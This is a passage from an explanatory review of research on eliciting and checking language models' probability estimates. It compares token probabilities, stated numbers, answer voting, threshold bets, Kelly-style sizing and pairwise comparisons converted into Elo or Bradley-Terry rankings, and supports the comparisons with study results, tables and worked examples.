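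Another run might stress inflation and end with "No", giving "Yes" a probability of perhaps 2%. If seven runs in ten reach "Yes", the average token probability is 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 2%, or about 69%, which is almost the same as the 70% yes-frequency. So after written reasoning, one token probability mostly reflects the conclusion that run reached. Averaging over many runs takes about as much compute as voting and gives similarly sharp probabilities.

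A model can also settle on an answer without writing any reasoning, as in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026). Landesberg had a model judge 490 pairs of chatbot responses. In one version, the model wrote "A" or "B" for the better response, and Landesberg read the token probabilities. In another, it stated the probability that A was better. These are the same two formats used for forecasts and for confidence in quiz answers, though the task is different. The table groups the pairs by the probability the model gave to A.

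| Range for A | Average stated probability | A was better | Average token probability | A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 17% | 12% | 3% | 31% |
| 20–40% | 29% | 41% | 31% | 57% |
| 40–60% | 43% | 53% | 50% | 38% |
| 60–80% | 69% | 46% | 69% | 36% |
| 80–100% | 88% | 76% | 98% | 61% |

The average gap over the five ranges was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Most of the token probabilities fell in the two end ranges, where the gaps were 0.29 and 0.37, so weighting the ranges by the number of pairs would probably increase their average gap. Landesberg's explanation is much the same as the one above. The token probability reflects the model's certainty once it has chosen an answer, while asking for a number makes it account for its uncertainty.

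The stated probabilities also had a problem. They separated strong cases from weak ones fairly well, but they contained little information in the middle. In the range where the model gave A an average of 69%, A was better only 46% of the time, less often than in the range where the average was 43%. With 490 pairs spread over five ranges, some of this could be chance.

### When answer frequencies are calibrated

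Voting can measure a model's uncertainty well under some conditions, as Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers at temperature 1 to each of many trivia and mathematics questions and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 such experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

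Base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. If a model gave the same answer to a question in 70% of its attempts, that answer was right about 70% of the time. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, although they got fewer questions right.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation based on the pretraining penalty, which is a log score. Suppose a base model gives 70% of its probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time. If everything else is treated as a single alternative, the model's average penalty is 0.696. Lowering that probability to 60% would reduce the penalty to 0.673. Pretraining should make such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict how its answers will divide before it writes the first token. This is plausible for a question about the capital of France but not for a long calculation.

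They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when it has no improvements of this kind left to make. They have only partial proofs that pretraining finds these improvements, so that step depends more on the experiments. In one experiment, they trained a small add-on to predict the spread of a model's final answers from the question alone. The base models for which this was easy were also better calibrated.

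The explanation implies that both reasoning and later training can break the calibration, and the experiments found both effects. Base models that reasoned through math problems became underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but many individual attempts went wrong, so the share of attempts that gave this answer was lower than its actual chance of being right. Models trained to follow instructions were often overconfident. For Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated, but further training to prefer some answers over others made calibration much worse.

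This means that voting works best in models that few people use for forecasting. Current commercial models have had extensive reward training, and many always reason before answering. A base model that answers "Yes" or "No" in one word can predict its split before it starts, since the split is the probability of its first token. But the explanation also assumes that questions resemble those in the training text. Questions about later events may not, and Nakkiran and colleagues did not test forecasts. A base model that answers in one word would also miss any accuracy it could gain by reasoning about the news.

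### The effect of words and their order

A model's token probabilities may not reflect the correct probability even when it can be calculated from the prompt. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences about drawing a marble at random from a bag, and the model had to supply the color. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, when the correct figure is 50.3%. For the counts alone to produce this, the odds of 99 to 98 would have to be raised to a power k of about 570.

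Other models were less extreme but also poorly calibrated. Always giving 70% to the more numerous color did better than all 12 models in the study. Instruction tuning made the models much more likely to answer with one of the two colors, but it also concentrated the probability on a single color. The uncertainty in the tuned models' answers, measured as entropy, was about half of what the mix of marbles implied.

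When a prompt listed purple first and white second, GPT-4o mini favored purple for all 100 pairs of numbers that Lovering and colleagues tried, regardless of which color was more numerous. When white came first, the model tended to choose the more numerous color. Other models preferred whichever color came second. These effects differed between models and between words, so a single correction would not remove them.

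A model that completes a sentence about marbles may not be expressing a probability at all. A person who had to name one color could sensibly answer "red" every time. Likewise, the probability a model assigns to "Yes" may not be a forecast. The effect of word order also suggests that "Yes or No" and "No or Yes" might produce different probabilities, though Lovering and colleagues did not test yes/no questions. Asking in both orders and averaging would cancel some of this difference. Wording affects stated numbers too, but on Prophet Arena rewording the prompt changed their Brier scores by only about 0.01.

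### Up, down or no change

In one forecasting task, a choice between fixed answers did slightly better than numbers. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* tested six small open models on 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a news story. The models rated the likelihood of the event before and after seeing the news, and the researchers checked whether the rating moved in the same direction as the human crowd's forecast. They made the same check using token probabilities averaged over the whole answer. The stated ratings agreed with the crowd more often in all six models, but always by less than one percentage point.

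The researchers then asked the models directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time, compared with 34% when the researchers inferred the direction by subtracting one of its stated ratings from the other. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the direct question raised agreement from 35% to 47%. A direct question avoids subtracting two noisy ratings, which can easily give the wrong sign.

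Random guessing among three options would be right a third of the time, so 49% is a modest result. The larger models also strongly tended to answer that nothing should change, which may have raised their scores if the crowd often made no change. The scores measured agreement with other forecasters, not with what eventually happened.

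## Do bets and threshold decisions reveal a model's belief better than its stated number?

A plain yes/no question shows only which outcome a model considers likelier. A question whose answer depends on how likely the model thinks the event is, such as "Would you take this bet at 4:1?", reveals more. For the strongest models tested, such questions reveal little beyond the stated probability. Weaker models often make decisions that don't match their stated probabilities, and it is unclear which better reflects their beliefs.

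### Closing in on a probability

Suppose a bet wins r points if an event happens and loses one point if it doesn't. If p is the probability of the event, the expected gain is rp − (1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds 1/(r + 1). A model that accepts the bet at r = 4 therefore gives the event a probability above 20%, if it maximizes its expected points. Values of r below 1 test for probabilities above 50%. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) gives the example of a bet that wins 4 euros or loses 6, which is acceptable to someone whose degree of belief is at least 60%, since r is 4/6 and 1/(r + 1) is 0.6.

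Seven such questions can locate a belief to within one percentage point, because each answer halves the remaining range, leaving 1/128 of the original after seven. The table shows this for a model that believes an event has a 71.6% chance. On the right, the model gets the first question wrong and all the others right.

| Question | Is it above... | Answer | Range left | Is it above... | Answer | Range left |
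|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%? | Yes | 50–100% | 50%? | No (wrong) | 0–50% |
| 2 | 75%? | No | 50–75% | 25%? | Yes | 25–50% |
| 3 | 62%? | Yes | 62–75% | 37%? | Yes | 37–50% |
| 4 | 68%? | Yes | 68–75% | 43%? | Yes | 43–50% |
| 5 | 71%? | Yes | 71–75% | 46%? | Yes | 46–50% |
| 6 | 73%? | No | 71–73% | 48%? | Yes | 48–50% |
| 7 | 72%? | No | 71–72% | 49%? | Yes | 49–50% |

The wrong answer moves the estimate by 22 points. If the belief was correct, that adds 0.049 to the expected Brier score, nearly 80 times the most that rounding to five points can add. A single mistake always leaves the estimate next to the threshold where it happened, so a wrong answer at 75% would have moved the estimate by only 4 points. But the seven answers don't reveal the mistake, since every sequence of answers leads to some range. Asking at every 10 points from 10% to 90% is coarser but can expose errors,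 because a "No" at 50% contradicts a "Yes" at 60%.

A model is less likely to answer a threshold question wrongly if it decides sharply. Suppose, as before, that its odds of answering "Yes" at a 50% threshold are the odds of the event raised to a power k, so that a higher k means sharper decisions. With a belief of 71.6%, the model answers wrongly 28% of the time if k is 1 and 1% of the time if k is 5. Sharp decisions therefore make threshold answers more reliable, even though the frequency of "Yes" becomes a poor estimate of the probability the model believes.

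### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model's numbers and decisions fit together well enough to come from a single belief. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- Kidney disease. The model read a patient's profile from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- Werewolf, a game in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. The model read part of a game between language models and judged whether a certain player was one.
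- Social science. The model read two versions of a survey experiment and judged whether the average response would be higher in version A.

Of the three domains, the survey experiments come closest to forecasting, although they had already taken place. None of the three measures a model's confidence in its own answers.

Nine models answered 16 prompts about each case, reasoning before each answer. They gave a probability, a five-point rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", a choice among five probability ranges, and 13 yes/no decisions. One decision, such as whether to screen the patient, had no stated threshold. The other twelve covered four thresholds (5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%), each expressed in three ways. For 20%, the models were told to screen if the probability is at least 20%, asked whether to screen when a missed case is four times as bad as a needless screening, and offered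 a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each model holds one hidden belief about each case, a number z between 0 and 1, and that every answer depends on it. For a yes/no decision, the main formula is:

log-odds of "Yes" = a + b × (log-odds of z)

The values of a and b differ between questions, and b must be positive, so a higher belief always makes "Yes" more likely. The model's actual threshold is the value of z whose log-odds equal −a/b, where "Yes" has a 50% chance. Like k above, b measures how sharply the chance of "Yes" rises around the threshold. If the threshold is 20% and b is 3, the model answers "Yes" 8% of the time when z is 10%, 50% when z is 20%, and 83% when z is 30%. In its own formula, the stated probability is a noisy reading that equals z on average.

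They fitted these formulas on most of the cases. On the remaining cases, they inferred z from a model's numbers and ratings and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the numbers and ratings. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80 to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not help.

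They also predicted each of the other 15 answers from the stated probability alone, and again from the stated probability plus the other 14. If the stated probability alone ordered 87% of pairs correctly and adding the other answers raised that to 90%, the stated probability would provide 37 of the 40 percentage points gained over guessing (50%), or about 93% of the improvement. For the best models, the actual figure was over 90%, so the 14 additional answers, most of them bets and other decisions, contributed less than a tenth of the improvement. In weaker models, the stated probability accounted for much less.

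### The same odds, different decisions

A model that follows instructions exactly should use the same threshold however the prompt expresses it. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models in the study, came close. Qwen3 32B was less consistent, and Gemma 3 4B was even less so. The weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action.

Smolin and Wilder point out that such caution could be rational aversion to risk. A model that weighs losses twice as heavily as gains should accept a 4:1 bet only if 4p is greater than 2(1 − p), so only if p is above 33%. If it believes 30% and declines, an observer who assumes a 20% threshold will wrongly conclude that its belief is below 20%. Bets therefore reflect both belief and attitude to risk. A question can state the threshold instead of the payoffs, but the model must then compare a probability with a number,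 which is close to being asked for the probability.

The size of a bet could reveal a precise probability in one answer. Suppose a market prices an event at m and a gambler believes its probability is p. Under the Kelly criterion, a gambler who wants to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth should stake a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of that wealth on the event. Staking $18.30 out of $100 at a price of 45.4% therefore implies a belief of 55.4%.

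Models do not follow the Kelly criterion, a formula for sizing bets, reliably enough for their bets to reveal their beliefs. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet an invented currency on whether other models would answer questions correctly. Qwen 3 Max Thinking generally bet more when it had a bigger advantage, as the criterion recommends. But in the first round of its second run, it bet the minimum on every question, so those bets did not show which answers it trusted. Grok 4 Expert and Mistral Large 2 sometimes bet too much or too little for the difficulty of the question.

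### What the 90% figure leaves open

Smolin and Wilder's result shows that a strong model's stated probability predicts its decisions well. It doesn't show that the probability is precise, because the answers it predicts are coarse. A probability rounded to the nearest five points would probably predict them almost as well. The four thresholds are also all at or below one third. In the Werewolf test cases, 48% of the players in question were werewolves, so a well-informed model should often have answered "Yes" at every threshold. It would have given those same answers whether it believed the probability was 60% or 80%.

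The 90% figure also depends only on the order of the predictions, so it would stay the same if a model halved all its probabilities. Smolin and Wilder got similar results with a measure based on squared errors, but that calculation used a formula fitted to each question, which can correct for a consistent distortion.

A close match between actual and instructed thresholds also doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate. Because the formulas tie z to the stated probability, a match means only that the model's decisions agree with its numbers. For example, a model could say 40% for patients of whom only 20% are ill and screen them whenever the threshold is below 40%. Its decisions would be consistent with its stated probability, but it would order many needless tests.

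Models often seem to act in line with their stated confidence even when that confidence is wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chance of succeeding at a task and decided whether to accept contracts on which failure was costly. Their decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but every model tested was overconfident. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* had four models answer questions, rate their confidence and then decide whether to give the answer to a user. The ratings predicted that decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right.

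### Bets against the model's own forecast

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found much larger gaps between models' stated beliefs and their actions. The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to forecast 366 events from Metaculus. They measured each belief both as a stated probability and as the token probability of "T" for true. They then gave the models a market price and asked them to bet up to $100. A model that assigns an event a 30% probability should bet on "No" if the price of "Yes" is 45%.

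No model bet on the side its belief favored more than 79% of the time in any setting, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more than half the time. When the researchers told models to use the Kelly criterion, most were further from the ideal bet, on average, than if they had never bet.

The models did understand the task. When Pal and colleagues offered bets on a fair coin at prices of 25% and 75%, GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amount. Every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side.

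But the coin test left out two difficulties of the real bets. First, a model may estimate an event's probability differently each time. If its estimates average 5 points below the market price, with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 31% of them will be above the price, and a bet based on one of those will seem to contradict the model's usual belief. Second, the price gives the model new information. If the model moves its estimate part of the way toward the price, it should bet less but stay on the same side.

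Neither effect explains why the GPT models chose the wrong side more than half the time, since random variation alone would lead to the right side at least half the time. The prompt may have contributed. The published example of the betting prompt contains one sample calculation, for a bet on "Yes" by someone whose estimate is ten points above the price, while the published coin prompt has a sample bet on each side. If all the Metaculus prompts followed the published example, they may have biased models toward "Yes". That would also fit the high correlation (about 85 to 90%) in the models' choices of side whether the prompt told them to maximize money or its logarithm.

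Pal and colleagues also challenged models' answers to quiz questions, to see whether the models stuck more often to answers they were more confident in. GPT-4o did so fairly consistently, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 between its confidence and its rate of sticking to an answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was 0.44. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B tended to stick less often to answers it was more confident in, with a correlation of −0.89.

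*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering questions even when the penalties for wrong answers were high. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and declining scores 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. The models' stated confidence was often a useful guide to which questions they should skip, and applying a simple cutoff to it would have led to better decisions than the models made.

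### What a decision reveals beyond the number

A model's decision depends on its preferences as well as its beliefs. Wilder observes in *do llms have beliefs* that strange enough beliefs and preferences could explain any behavior, so a test needs some standard of rationality. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised tests that do not require knowing the model's preferences.

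They gave four models information about patients and asked, in separate conversations, for the probability of a condition and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, infants with fever and infants with persistent crying, with 200 cases each and five repetitions.

If a model's stated probability contains all the information the model has about whether a patient is ill, its decision should not improve the prediction. Suppose a model gives 30% for a hundred patients, diagnoses half of them and defers on the rest. If the diagnosed patients are ill more often, the decisions contain information that the stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues found statistically detectable extra information of this kind in all 16 combinations of model and task. The table shows how much adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the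 Brier score for predictions of illness.

| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% | 7% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22% | −3% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 11% | 5% | 30% | 15% |

If the stated probability alone had a Brier score of 0.15, a 5% improvement would lower the score by 0.0075. That gain is modest, but larger than any loss from rounding to the nearest five or ten percentage points.

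These gains do not prove that models' stated probabilities leave out part of what they believe, because each decision came from a new conversation and so also served as a second, independent estimate. If a model's estimate for the same patient varies from 20% to 40% between runs, a second estimate helps even when every decision follows perfectly from the belief behind it. A decision may also distinguish two patients whose probabilities the model rounded to 30%. Asking for the probability a second time might have helped just as much, but Yamin and colleagues do not report that comparison.

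Smolin and Wilder's results fit this explanation. When they inferred the belief from all 16 answers, which averages out much of the noise, the decisions of the most capable models revealed little about the true outcome beyond what the inferred belief did. Their measure of this extra information was below 5%. The comparison slightly favors the inferred belief, because it was based partly on the decisions.

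Yamin and colleagues also checked whether models' actions shifted in the right direction as their stated probabilities rose. The actions clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. Six results were inconclusive, and Llama 4 Scout failed the test on fever.

### Numbers that contradict each other

A model can act on its numbers even when they don't obey the rules of probability. Yamin and colleagues checked whether each model's probability for a patient with a missing detail matched the average of its probabilities for each possible value of that detail, weighted by how likely the model considered each value. The discrepancies were mostly much larger than those of a simple statistical model fitted to the true frequencies. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this check. In the stock forecasts that Andrews and Sarkar studied, contradictions were common but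 mostly small. A gambler betting against GPT-OSS-120B could guarantee a profit of at least 0.1% of the stakes in 48 of 100 cases, but at least 1% in only six.

Bayes' theorem gives another test of consistency because it determines how far new evidence should move a belief. Pal and colleagues showed models some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. They read each belief from the token probabilities of "T" and "F". They also asked how likely the new measurements would be with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' theorem to calculate what the second belief should have been. The mean squared gap between the calculated belief and the model's actual second belief was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and about 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which correspond to typical gaps of about 24 and 50 percentage points. For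 every model except GPT-4o, the calculated belief predicted the diagnosis better than the model's own second answer.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) often found the opposite in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*. They compared several ways for models to take evidence into account and measured how far each departed from Bayes' theorem. Some were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. These rules of thumb often performed better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation.

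When a model's assumptions are wrong, an answer that contradicts them can be more accurate than one that follows from them. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease and a test gives the right result 80% of the time, but a model's estimate of the test's accuracy is 99%. After a positive test, Bayes' theorem gives a 92% chance of disease using the model's estimate, while the correct figure is 31%. An answer of 40% would be inconsistent with the model's assumptions but much closer to the truth. Chen and colleagues conclude that models' probabilistic beliefs about the world are partly wrong, so making their numbers consistent will not necessarily improve their forecasts.

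### Why the studies disagree

Stronger models seem to be more consistent. Smolin and Wilder found this across nine models, and Llama 4 Scout did worst in Yamin and colleagues' table. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier work in which larger models broke rules of logic and probability less often. Pal and colleagues tested older models, which may explain part of the gap. In three of their four settings, models that forecast better also bet more consistently, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.64. But with only seven models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant.

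The task also matters. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, decisions added 18% to the accuracy of predictions about heart disease but nothing for fever or diabetes. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-5's and Llama 4 Scout's average results.

But the studies' results probably differ mainly because they measured different things. Smolin and Wilder fitted a separate threshold to each question. If a model accepted a 4:1 bet only when it put the chance of winning at 33% or more, its choices would be easy to predict, so it would score well. Pal and colleagues compared each bet with what the model should have done given its stated belief, so the same habit would count as an error. Their thresholds were also market prices, which are often so close to a model's own estimate that a small change in the estimate reverses the bet.

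Those changes can be large. In a separate experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model's answers also predicted its other answers better when they all followed the same reasoning. *From Prompts to Posteriors* likewise found that strong models' probabilities were mostly consistent within a conversation but often contradicted each other across conversations.

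Anyone using a series of threshold questions should therefore have the model reason once, then ask each question in a separate copy of the conversation that includes that reasoning. If the model can see its earlier answers, it may keep the later ones consistent with them. Even with this method, the answers may not give a better forecast than the stated probability. None of these studies built a probability from threshold answers alone and compared its accuracy with the stated number's.

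## Can a model compare two likelihoods better than it can score one?

Unlike a threshold question, a pairwise comparison doesn't require a model to produce or interpret a number. On quiz questions, scores built from these comparisons separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than stated confidence did. A test on the likelihood of everyday statements found the opposite.

A model that cannot tell 85% confidence from 90% may still be able to identify which of two answers it is more confident in. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, argue that training data contains few realistic examples of graded confidence, so models have little basis for choosing a number. A comparison gives the model a second answer to judge the first against. It can also be correct when the ratings themselves are wrong, since a model that adds ten points to every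 rating still puts two answers in the right order.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Shrivastava and colleagues' method has five steps:

1. The model answers every question.
2. The researchers pair each question with up to 15 others, chosen at random.
3. They show the model both questions with its answers and ask which one it is more confident it answered correctly.
4. A rating formula treats each question as a player and each comparison as a match, and turns the wins and losses into scores.
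5. They rescale the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

One of the formulas they tried is Elo, the rating system used in chess. If the winner of a match was rated W and the loser L, the formula gave the winner a 1/(1 + 10^((L − W)/K)) chance of winning, where K is a constant. The winner gains K times its predicted chance of losing, and the loser drops by the same amount, so surprising results change the ratings most. The table shows an example with three questions and K set to 100.

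| Result | Predicted chance of that result | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| A beats B | 50% | 1050 | 950 | 1000 |
| B beats C | 24% | 1050 | 1026 | 924 |
| A beats C | 95% | 1055 | 1026 | 919 |

After rescaling, A scores 1, B scores 0.79 and C scores 0. Processing the same three results in a different order (A beats C, then A beats B, then B beats C) changes B's score to 0.61. Shrivastava and colleagues go through the results several times to help the ratings stabilize.

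Another formula, Bradley-Terry, uses all the results at once, so their order doesn't matter. It gives each question a positive score and assumes that the probability of A beating B is A's score divided by the sum of their scores. Software then finds the scores that make the results most likely. Suppose that over many comparisons A beats B three times in four, and B beats C three times in four. Scores of 9 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C fit these results and predict that A will beat C nine times in ten.

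### Gains on quiz questions

Shrivastava and colleagues tested five models on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions, using 250 questions from each. They measured each model's accuracy after dropping its least certain answers, averaged over every possible share of answers kept. If a model is right 80% of the time, dropping answers at random gives an average of 80%, and dropping all the wrong answers first gives about 98%. The table shows the gain from comparisons, in percentage points.

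| Model | Gain over stated confidence | Gain over repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Average | 3.5 | 1.7 |

For repeated sampling, the model answered each question 15 times and rated its confidence each time, and the researchers combined the results into one answer and one confidence rating.

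Some of the gain over stated confidence probably comes from breaking ties. According to earlier work that Shrivastava and colleagues cite, GPT-4 gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half the questions in 12 datasets. Their measure puts tied answers in random order, so any method that produces finer scores has an advantage. Repeated sampling also breaks ties, so it is harder to beat than stated confidence. Llama accounts for more than half of the total gain over repeated sampling, and the other four models gained only 0.9 points on average. Repeated sampling can also change which answer the model gives, so the repeated-sampling column may partly reflect differences in accuracy.

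The results varied by subject. For Llama, comparisons raised the measure on college chemistry from 0.59 to 0.75. But repeated sampling did better than comparisons on all three sets of commonsense questions. Asking GPT-4o to reason before each comparison slightly lowered its average, from 87.2% to 86.8%.

The average fell to 81.9%, below the 84.0% for stated confidence, when GPT-4o's answers were hidden and the prompt asked which question was harder. So much of the benefit depended on seeing the answers. When a forecaster asks a model which of two events is more likely, the model has no answers to inspect.

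No published study seems to have repeated the full comparison on newer models. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) used the method on programming questions but did not test whether it was better at identifying right answers. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) found that small Llama models did better when they chose between a claim and its opposite in one question than when they rated each separately from 0 to 10. But the researchers read the paired choice from token probabilities, so the comparison itself may not explain the improvement.

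### When comparison did worse

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, tried using comparisons to produce training data for a probability estimator. Their task was closer to forecasting than a quiz is. Each item had a short description of a scene and a statement about it, and people had rated how likely the statement was to be true. The researchers used only items where the description neither implied the statement nor ruled it out.

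Two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters judged which of two statements was more likely, each given its own description. Models sometimes favor whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked in both orders and counted a draw if the choice changed. They used TrueSkill to combine the results into ratings. TrueSkill is a rating system related to Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

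For one model, the ranking built from its comparisons had a correlation of 0.64 with people's ratings, compared with 0.69 when the model stated a probability. For the other, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.74. About a quarter of the individual comparisons disagreed with people's ratings. In a separate test, GPT-4o made fewer such errors when the two ratings were further apart, so comparisons were least reliable between close ratings, where a finer scale would help most.

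Wang and colleagues attribute the noise to comparing unrelated passages. A model has to estimate both likelihoods to judge whether a dog is more likely to be out in the snow than two girls are to be at a convention, so the comparison saves no work. Comparisons between related items might work better. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites a study in which models compared documents as answers to the same search query, which beat scoring each document separately by more than 10% on average.

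Relatedness can't be the whole explanation, because Shrivastava and colleagues also paired questions at random within each subject. Another possible reason is that Wang and colleagues used reasoning models, whose stated numbers may have been harder to improve on. Also, one study checked answers against the truth, and the other checked them against people's opinions.

In *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) had a model judge how plausible wrong answers to each question were, then used the results to estimate the question's difficulty. Comparing answers in pairs gave better estimates than scoring them one at a time on only one of four question sets. Having the model write the whole list of answers with their scores in a single reply worked best on all four. On one snooker question, the model gave most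 answers 1 out of 100 when it saw them separately but used a wider range of scores when it scored them together.

### Preferences that go in circles

A model may rate A as more likely than B, B as more likely than C, and C as more likely than A. No set of fixed probabilities can produce such a cycle. Mozafari and colleagues show many inconsistent comparisons for the snooker question, but they present this as an example, not a measured rate.

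In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) measure the problem as the share of all three-item groups that form a cycle. Choosing by coin flip gives 25%, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. They tested three small open models on ranking homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama produced the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings changed the least when the researchers repeated the process with a new random selection of pairs. A low rate of cycles therefore doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. It doesn't guarantee an accurate one either, since a judge who always ranked patients alphabetically would never produce a cycle.

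A model that has underlying estimates can also produce cycles because, as with bets, random variation in those estimates can reverse the order of two events that are about equally likely. Earlier research cited by Pokharel and colleagues found more inconsistency in comparisons between items of similar quality. Given enough comparisons, Elo and Bradley-Terry can average out these random errors, but they cannot correct a consistent bias.

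### A test on real events

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used comparisons to forecast how much money 30 technology projects would raise on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. All the projects launched after the models' training ended, and the researchers registered the forecasts before fundraising closed. Each model read anonymous summaries of two projects, analyzed them and chose the one it expected to raise more. It did this for every pair in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and its ranking ordered the projects by number of wins.

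Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking put 79% of the pairs of projects in the right order by amount raised. The best of three investors with business-school training got 67% right, and a ranking built from the choices of 346 managers got 56%. The models' results were somewhat weaker on another 26 projects. The amounts raised ranged from $10 to $481,926, so the two projects in many of the pairs had raised very different amounts.

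The experiment shows that comparisons can produce a useful ranking of future outcomes. It doesn't show that they work better than direct estimates, because it compared models with people rather than one question format with another. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) notes that studies of pairwise comparison often lack an adequate test against one-by-one scoring. The experiment also ranked projects by amount of money, so it gave no probability that any project would reach a particular target.

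Anyone who adapts Shrivastava and colleagues' method to forecasts would also have to ask the model which event is more likely, instead of which forecast it is more confident in. A model can be very confident that a 2% event will not happen, so ranking forecasts by confidence would put that event near the top.

### From a ranking to a probability

Even a perfect ranking of events doesn't give their probabilities. In the Bradley-Terry example, scores of 90, 30 and 10 would fit the results as well as 9, 3 and 1. The ratios between scores show how consistently the model picks one event over another, which depends both on how far apart the probabilities are and on how strongly the model's choices respond to that difference.

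To turn comparisons into probabilities, a forecaster needs to include some events whose chances are known. Suppose the chances of A and C are known, and equal steps in the logarithm of the score correspond to equal steps in log-odds. The same comparisons then imply very different probabilities for B, depending on the chances of A and C.

| Known chance of A | Known chance of C | Implied chance of B |
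|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 97% |
| 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 3% |

Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 does not solve this. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* measured overconfidence by subtracting each model's accuracy from its average rescaled score, and suggested that the better models might be underconfident. But even a model that got every question right would have one answer with a rescaled score of 0, so its average would be below 1 and it would look underconfident however confident it was.

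Past events of the same type are more natural anchors than dice or cards. If 30% of past bills with similar scores became law, 30% is a reasonable estimate for a new one. The past events must be recent enough that the model did not learn their outcomes in training. Dice and cards have known chances, but a rate cut and a die roll are unrelated, and Wang and colleagues found that comparisons between unrelated events are noisy. If the prompt states the chance of the roll, the comparison also becomes a threshold question.

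### The cost of ranking 100 events

Comparing every pair of 100 events takes 4,950 questions, or 9,900 in both orders. The table shows some cheaper designs.

| Design | Questions for 100 events |
|---|---|
| State a probability for each event | 100 |
| Place each event among 19 anchors, from 5% to 95% | Up to 500 |
| Compare each event with 5 others at random | 500 |
| Sort the events, using each answer once | Up to 573 |
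| Compare each event with 15 others at random | 1,500 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | 9,900 |

The count for anchors assumes that each question halves the remaining range, as with threshold questions. Sorting programs use fewer questions by assuming that if A is more likely than B and B is more likely than C, then A is more likely than C. They never check this, so they cannot detect cycles, and one wrong answer can put an event far from its proper place. Comparing random pairs takes about as many questions but lets later results correct earlier mistakes.

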